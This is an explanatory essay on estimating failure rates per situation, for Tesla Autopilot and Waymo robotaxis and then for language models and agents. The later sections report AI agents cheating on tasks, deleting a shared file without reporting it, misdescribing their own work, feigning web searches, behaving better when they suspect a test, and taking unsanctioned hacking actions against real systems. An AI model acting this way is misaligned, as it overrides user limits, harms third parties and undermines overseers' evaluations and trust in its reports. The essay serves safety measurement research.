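Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. From 2018 the company published quarterly figures for miles driven per crash, counting a crash when an airbag or other active restraint deployed. From July 2018 to March 2021, cars averaged 27.6 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot on, 43% fewer than the 48.7 they averaged with only active safety features on, such as automatic emergency braking.

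*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) attributes most of that gap to where people used Autopilot. The mileage data came from a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, that recorded 323,384 miles, many around Boston. Drivers did 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways, but only 30% of their other miles. Goodall took the difference in risk from an older study of 3,500 American drivers in their own cars, who crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them.

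These numbers are enough to split Tesla's average in two. In the first quarter of 2021 the Autopilot rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If *r* is the rate on freeways, then

0.93*r* + 0.07 × 2.01*r* = 23.9

so *r* is 22.3, and the rate on other roads is 44.9. Goodall then recombined the two rates using the ordinary American mix of 28% freeway and 72% other roads, which gives 38.6. The same steps raise the rate for active safety alone only from 48.8 to 49.5. Over all eleven quarters, the advantage of Autopilot shrank from 43% to 10%. In two of the quarters the adjusted rate was higher with Autopilot than without it.

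The 10% is sensitive to which crashes the 2.01 is based on. The table repeats the calculation with the other severity classes Goodall lists.

| Crashes used to compare road types | Rate off freeways divided by rate on freeways | Adjusted rate with Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployed | 0.90 | 47% lower |
| Severe | 1.83 | 15% lower |
| Severe or police-reportable (Goodall's choice) | 2.01 | 10% lower |
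| All, including minor | 3.38 | 30% higher |

Airbag crashes seem closest to Tesla's definition, but the older study recorded only about nine, far too few to compare two types of road. Tesla also says its definition covers nearly any crash above about 12 mph, which is why Goodall preferred the broader class. At a ratio of 2.3, Autopilot's advantage disappears. The published figures seem neither to show a large benefit from Autopilot nor to rule one out.

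Tesla owners are concentrated between the ages of 50 and 70, so Goodall also adjusted the reported crash rates to match the age mix of American drivers, which raised them by about 11%. This adjustment matters for comparisons with the general public, but much less for comparing Autopilot with manual driving by the same owners. Drivers often switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, so the riskier moments may fall into the manual miles, although Tesla does count a crash against Autopilot if it was on within the previous five seconds. Tesla published neither crash counts nor total miles with these rates, so nobody outside the company can calculate a confidence interval.

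Tesla revised its past safety reports in January 2023. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2023) compares the original and revised versions. The Autopilot rates changed by 3.6% on average, which Tesla attributed to duplicate records and crashes without a restraint deployment. Tesla also made a bigger change by merging its two categories of driving without Autopilot. A merged rate should lie between the two rates it combines, but in eight of eleven quarters it was higher than both. In the third quarter of 2019, rates of 37.0 and 54.9 were replaced by a merged rate of 64.1.

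The revised data raised the average comparison rate for the eleven quarters in Goodall's first paper from 48.7 to 71.3, and Autopilot's apparent advantage from 43% to 62%. Goodall considers several explanations, including crashes or miles missing from the revised data, and says only more information from Tesla could settle the matter.

Averages like these can't show how a system performs in fog or glare, two of the conditions NHTSA asked Tesla about in its July 2026 letter.

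### Waymo's average

Waymo's taxis have no driver to take over before a difficult manoeuvre. In September 2026 the company reported that, over 271 million driverless miles through June, its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The reductions were larger for pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). Waymo put the reduction in serious crashes at 95% (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

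The two headline numbers, 841 fewer crashes and an 82% reduction, imply about 1,026 crashes for human drivers and about 185 for Waymo's cars. If the human figure were exact, chance variation in Waymo's count would put the reduction anywhere from 79% to 84%. The human figure isn't exact, but it would have to be 5.5 times the true value to account for the whole difference.

Most of the uncertainty therefore lies in the human benchmark. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues described their method in the 2025 paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles. They took crashes from Waymo's reports to NHTSA and mileage from the company, and matched the human data by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human benchmark, with a 95%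 interval from 87% to 99%. Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common. For the rarest types, the lack of a significant increase is weak evidence, since a small count could hide a real one. The Waymo and human data may also differ in weather and time of day, which were not matched.

Earlier comparisons show why the matching matters. Goodall describes one that compared Waymo's crashes, mostly on local streets, with highway patrol figures that largely excluded those streets. Another found that other drivers rear-ended automated cars at five times the usual rate, but much of the difference came from the amount of city driving. Police records also miss many crashes involving human drivers. Surveys suggest that people never report about 15% of injury crashes, so an uncorrected benchmark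 makes human drivers look safer than they are.

An outside study also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Waymo's rate implies about 64 crashes, and with a count that size, chance alone would give a range from 60% to 76% for the reduction. Waymo's own figure of 82% covers more miles and only crashes with injuries, so the IIHS result shouldn't be treated as correcting it.

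Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects to the comparison, arguing that crash data for automated cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Perez (2026), in *What experts say about LA’s autonomous cars and their safety record*, describes the record as improving but subject to caveats.

The advantage may also vary by city. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception in its title. But a single city's crash rate is hard to estimate with so few crashes. Suppose a city supplied 2.5 million of the 50 million miles, over which human drivers would have about ten crashes. If Waymo's cars also had ten, their true rate could be anything from half the human rate to nearly twice it.

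### Freeway closures

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, first in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Fox News. Its cars had driven about 171 million driverless miles by the end of that year, so well over half of the miles in the September analysis date from before freeways became a regular part of the service.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, lists one incident on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. According to the report, the software either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating its 3,871 affected cars on 16 June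 and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back, with eight more incidents involving closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes three cars entering an active closure on Route 101 on 5 November. Another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

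California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions" into areas where people were working, despite the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then stopped all freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

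There were 13 named incidents in the 38 days up to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days up to 9 November. These counts are not enough to tell whether the June update helped, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, its report mentions "other events" without listing them, and its fleet had grown by the autumn. Estimating the failure rate requires the number of closures the cars met. Eleven failures in 1,000 independent closures would give a failure rate of 1.1% and a 95% upper bound of 1.8%. In 100,000 closures, both figures would be a hundred times lower.

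The incidents are not independent either. Seven cars with the same software made similar mistakes on the same day, which is closer to one repeated failure than to seven separate ones. Human drivers also stray into roadworks, but each car in a fleet can repeat the same error as soon as it arrives.

### School buses, floods and police officers

The school bus problem shows how a software release can worsen performance in a situation nobody meant to change. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars had long included a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting behind a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

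Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. The company finished installing a fix on 17 November, by which time it knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The total number of incidents behind NHTSA's review of that fix is secret, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post on the agency's filing. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix was inadequate or the later incidents had other causes.

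The table lists this recall and the four that followed. Waymo owns the cars and carries out a recall by changing their software or permitted routes, so the cars don't have to go to a garage.

| Situation | Recall | Cars | Incidents named | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software update; NHTSA is reviewing it |
| Flooded road with a higher speed limit | May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | Narrower operating conditions |
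| Freeway construction zone | June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 | Software update and operational changes |
| Closed freeway lane | November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving until there is a fix |
| Officer directing traffic | November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision | Software update |

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo excluded conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather controls and changes to its maps, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This was sensible because such situations are rare and dangerous, and waiting for enough floods to estimate a failure rate would have been reckless. The exclusion works only as well as Waymo can predict where water will collect, and nobody has published an error rate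 for those predictions either.

In the last case, a car obeyed a police officer's directions, something then blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says Waymo completed that update on 6 November, two weeks before announcing the recall.

The number of cars in a recall shows how many ran the defective software, but it does not measure exposure. The three recall reports from December 2025 to June 2026 contain no count of the school buses, flooded roads or construction zones that the cars met and handled correctly. Waymo probably has at least one such count, because in its school bus report it mentions an analysis of "increased rates" of passing buses and says that its safety board looked at how often human drivers do the same.

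### Why both findings can be true

Paoletto (2026) reports Waymo's response to the freeway ban in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The company says that the closure incidents involved no collisions or injuries, that it is working with the DMV to return to freeways, and that it paused elsewhere to "evaluate our performance". It also points to its lower rate of injury crashes.

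The ban can be justified even if all of this is right. An incursion without a crash doesn't count toward the injury rate, so the spring incidents did not affect the 82% figure. If all 13 had ended in injury crashes, Waymo's total would have risen from about 185 to 198, and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%. Such a small change in the average is easy to miss, even though up to 13 crashes among road workers would have been a scandal.

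The average is good evidence that replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars reduces injuries overall on the kinds of trips the cars have been making, but poor evidence about people who work behind traffic cones, who bear a risk that passengers and most pedestrians do not. If an acceptance rule sets a separate ceiling for each situation, a car with an excellent average can still fail by exceeding the ceiling in one situation.

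The DMV published neither a failure rate nor an upper bound on one, but it didn't need either to justify acting. The incidents recurred after a fix, a single bad one could kill several people, and the public data don't put an upper bound on how often they happen. Keeping the cars out until the evidence improves is therefore reasonable, and it does little harm while they can still use city streets. Banning them from every road would be much harder to defend, because the people who took other cars instead would probably suffer more injuries.

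In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies are investigating, according to Claims Journal. Collisions like this count toward the average, but one is far too few to estimate a rate for streets around schools, and an 82% reduction elsewhere doesn't show whether the car was driving suitably for that street.

### What a regulator would need

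To calculate failure rates by situation, a regulator would need five kinds of data from each company:

1. The number of times the cars met each situation, including every time nothing went wrong.
2. Every failure, with or without a crash, under a definition fixed in advance.
3. The place and time of each encounter, so that seven cars at one closure don't count as seven independent trials.
4. The software version, because an update can create a problem or cure one.
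5. Any help the car received from remote staff, since a rescued failure is still a failure of the software.

A fair comparison with human drivers would also need their failure rates in the same situations, such as how many times they enter a closed lane per closure they encounter.

Federal crash reporting was not designed to measure failure rates by operating situation. NHTSA's June 2021 order told manufacturers to report severe crashes with driver assistance in use, and all known crashes of more automated cars. It did not require them to report mileage, as Goodall points out, so the reports alone can't give even an overall crash rate. The order also doesn't cover failures that cause no crash, such as a car driving through a work zone without hitting anything. The public learns of these through recall reports, citations and other people's videos.

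California already required companies that test automated cars to report their crashes and their mileage, split between automated and manual driving. Those reports are enough to calculate an average crash rate, but not a rate per school bus or road closure encountered. Sierra Daily News reports that the state's updated regulations bring "broader data reporting". The new data will allow rates for each situation only if companies must also report uneventful encounters.

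The updated rules may also help because local emergency officials can now declare a temporary zone that automated cars must leave or stay out of. Each declaration creates a record of where and when the cars faced a demand, whether or not they detected the zone. School bus timetables and road agencies' schedules of planned closures could serve the same purpose. Matching these records against the cars' position logs would give an independent count of how often the cars encountered each situation.

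A sample of driving is enough to estimate exposure to common conditions. Goodall suggests saving short trip segments, selected to show ordinary driving, and comparing them with the crash records. Ten thousand random one-minute segments would give a good estimate of how much driving happens at night or in rain. But if cars spent one minute in 10,000 near a freeway closure, the same sample would contain about one such minute, so estimating exposure to closures requires the external records.

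According to KQED, the DMV says it will keep the freeway restriction until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. If the department wanted 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo's cars would have to encounter 2,995 independent closures without entering any. The restriction also covers testing, so the company would have to collect these encounters in other states, or in shadow mode with a person driving.

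## Measuring language models situation by situation

A regulator can list situations that a driverless taxi is likely to meet, such as school buses and road closures. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose language model, which may translate a letter, check a contract or rewrite a program. An agent built on such a model also runs commands and opens websites, often over hundreds of steps. Engineers can still count failures and calculate bounds on the failure rate, but they first have to decide what counts as a demand and as a situation, and the rate depends heavily on both choices.

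### Demands without an agreed list

A demand might be a single reply, a conversation or an agent's whole attempt at a task. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of overstepping its instructions at each step, independent of the other steps, it will overstep at least once in about 18% of 200-step tasks.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed 999 times and then fail. Repeating a request measures its failure probability precisely but reveals little about other requests. This matters because a company may send the same template 50,000 times a night, and a single flaw in the template can produce thousands of related failures.

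Anthropic's search for serious incidents shows how much a failure rate depends on which transcripts are counted in the denominator. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access. The scan found three cases of unauthorized access to outside systems, and a fourth was later found in transcripts it had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other internal work found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

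The first scan gives one incident per 47,000 transcripts and the last gives one per 120 million, but neither is much use as a failure rate. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet while its instructions described a simulation. The relevant denominator is the number of runs with that error. In the wide search, only 9.2 million transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a second look.

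### What an average over scenarios measures

Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It ranks 20 models by how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting it. The share of runs in which agents cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

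Each score is the mean of the 25 scenarios, so each scenario has a weight of 4%. A customer's work is unlikely to have that mix. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.8%, so its scenario rates add up to 25 × 0.8% = 20%. It therefore cheated in at most 20% of runs in any scenario, and no reweighting can raise its average above that. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 4.1%. The model could have cheated in about 4% of runs in every scenario, or in every run of one scenario and almost never in the others. In the second case, a customer who spent a fifth of the time on that kind of task would see a cheating rate of about 20%.

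Another benchmark suggests that Fable 5.2's failures are concentrated in a few environments. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick test, which its author calls tentative, that found almost no cheating in most environments. Two environments accounted for nearly all of the model's average of roughly 10%. Doubling the weight of those two would raise the average to about 20%, and leaving them out would reduce it to nearly zero. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 on this benchmark, but Gray Swan gives both models 4.1%, so which model looks safer depends on the choice of scenarios.

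A model's instructions are also part of its operating situation. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, for 1,518 runs. Cheating fell from 33.0% of runs to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviour and threatened disqualification, although four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt. Earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% of logs on one benchmark and 3.4% of successful runs in another study, so readers need the tasks, prompt and denominator to interpret a quoted rate.

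The counts also depend on the grader. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. Human reviewers also make mistakes. On first reading, peralice mistook some of the flagged Fable 5.2 runs for grader errors, and found only on a closer look that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

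A benchmark of this size can be used to rank models but not to certify one for a particular task, because even if a model never cheats in five runs of a variant, the 95% upper confidence bound on its cheating rate for that variant is 45%.

### Being tested as a situation

A language model can pick up signs that it is being tested and act on them, whereas a pedestrian detector responds to the image in front of it whether or not the image is part of a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

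If "the model suspects a test" counts as a situation, a test that nearly always raises that suspicion contains almost no data on how the model behaves without it. Suppose a model suspected a test in 96% of episodes and misbehaved in 3% of all episodes. All the misbehaviour could have occurred in the other 4%, so the rate there could be as high as 75%. Even if 1,000 episodes included no misbehaviour, the model would have been unsuspicious in only 40 of them, and the upper bound on its misbehaviour rate in that situation would be 7.2%.

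Real use has almost the opposite profile. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with real ChatGPT conversations. A separate copy of the model judged whether each transcript came from a test, and monitors searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about being tested or overseen.

| Sign of test awareness | Real conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating |
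|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Model reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

This mismatch can matter because a model's suspicion that it is being tested often changes its behaviour. In its own audits, Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect.

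Some experiments suggest that tests make models look safer than they are. In one environment designed to tempt models, peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. A correction factor measured on the predecessor would therefore have been badly wrong for Fable 5.2. The experiment may also understate the effect, because the model could have suspected a test even without the added line. Hobbhahn (2025) also reports, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that removing test awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it.

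Evaluations can also underestimate how well models behave in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest for the models that most often misidentified the purpose of the test.

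A model's false belief that it is being tested can itself be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Since the false belief can't explain all of the behaviour, an assessor should not discount a failure because the model believed it was in a test.

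### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid much of this problem by building the test from real use. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Grade the replies for known kinds of failure, search them for new kinds, and use the share of failures as a forecast.
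4. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

Replaying real conversations weights each situation by how often it occurs in real use, and the replayed conversations contain few signs of a test. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure for GPT-5.4. Where a rate changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparisons, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. But assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall, because many rates hardly changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator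 but behaves as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. For agents, the replay also has to reproduce files, websites and other tools. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate these for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the simulating model had aids such as the original code and records of past tool responses, a model asked to pick out the real session did little better than chance.

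Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) analyzed more models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found errors about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure linked to agents, such as misrepresenting finished work. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they contain little of the work agents now do.

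OpenAI's published figures group failures by kind, such as lying about tools or giving prohibited advice, rather than by the user's task. Each figure is therefore a pooled estimate over all tasks in the sampled ChatGPT conversations. If calculator hacking happens mostly in requests that involve arithmetic, an accountant will see it far more often than 35 times per 100,000 replies. The sample also leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files and products that other companies build on the model. The separate study of coding sessions is a first, very coarse division by situation.

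Williams and colleagues offer the forecasts as evidence for a release decision. A safety case would also need an upper bound for each important kind of task, a limit derived from the possible harm, and an allowance for grading errors. The forecasts are already valuable in one respect, because OpenAI can compare them with what happens after release.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

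A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from tests in which none occurs. They use each query's probability *p* of producing the failure, which a developer can measure even when it is tiny. The developer can sample many replies to the query or, if the failure is a reply with a particular wording, calculate the probability directly from the model.

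The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample:

1. Measure *p* for each of *m* test queries.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line: ln(share) = *a*ψ + *b*.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use. This gives ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.
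5. Convert back: *p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*))). This is the forecast for the worst of the *n* queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-worst has a 0.01% chance of producing the failure and the worst has a 0.1% chance. For simplicity, draw the line through these two points. As powers of ten, the probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent shrinks to three quarters of its size when the number of queries grows tenfold. The line continues this pattern:

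| Number of queries | Exponent | Failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with Claude models of the time. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. This accuracy is good enough to warn a developer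 about a problem, but not to support a numerical limit in a safety case.

The total risk also depends on queries other than the worst one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the failure, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk separately. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

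All these forecasts assume that the test has the same mix of queries as real use. Suppose the risky queries are all of one kind, which makes up 1% of the test and 10% of real use. The worst of 10,000 real queries is then comparable to the worst of 100,000 test queries, so the forecast in the table should be 2.1% instead of 0.56%. People who want the dangerous information will also change their requests until something works, which shifts the mix toward risky queries.

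A kind of query missing from the test is harder to allow for. If one query in 10,000 is of a kind that always produces the failure, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the fitted line does not account for them, but about ten would appear in 100,000 real queries. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast from live traffic after release. This would correct for a gradual change in the mix of queries, but would reveal a new kind only after users had started sending it.
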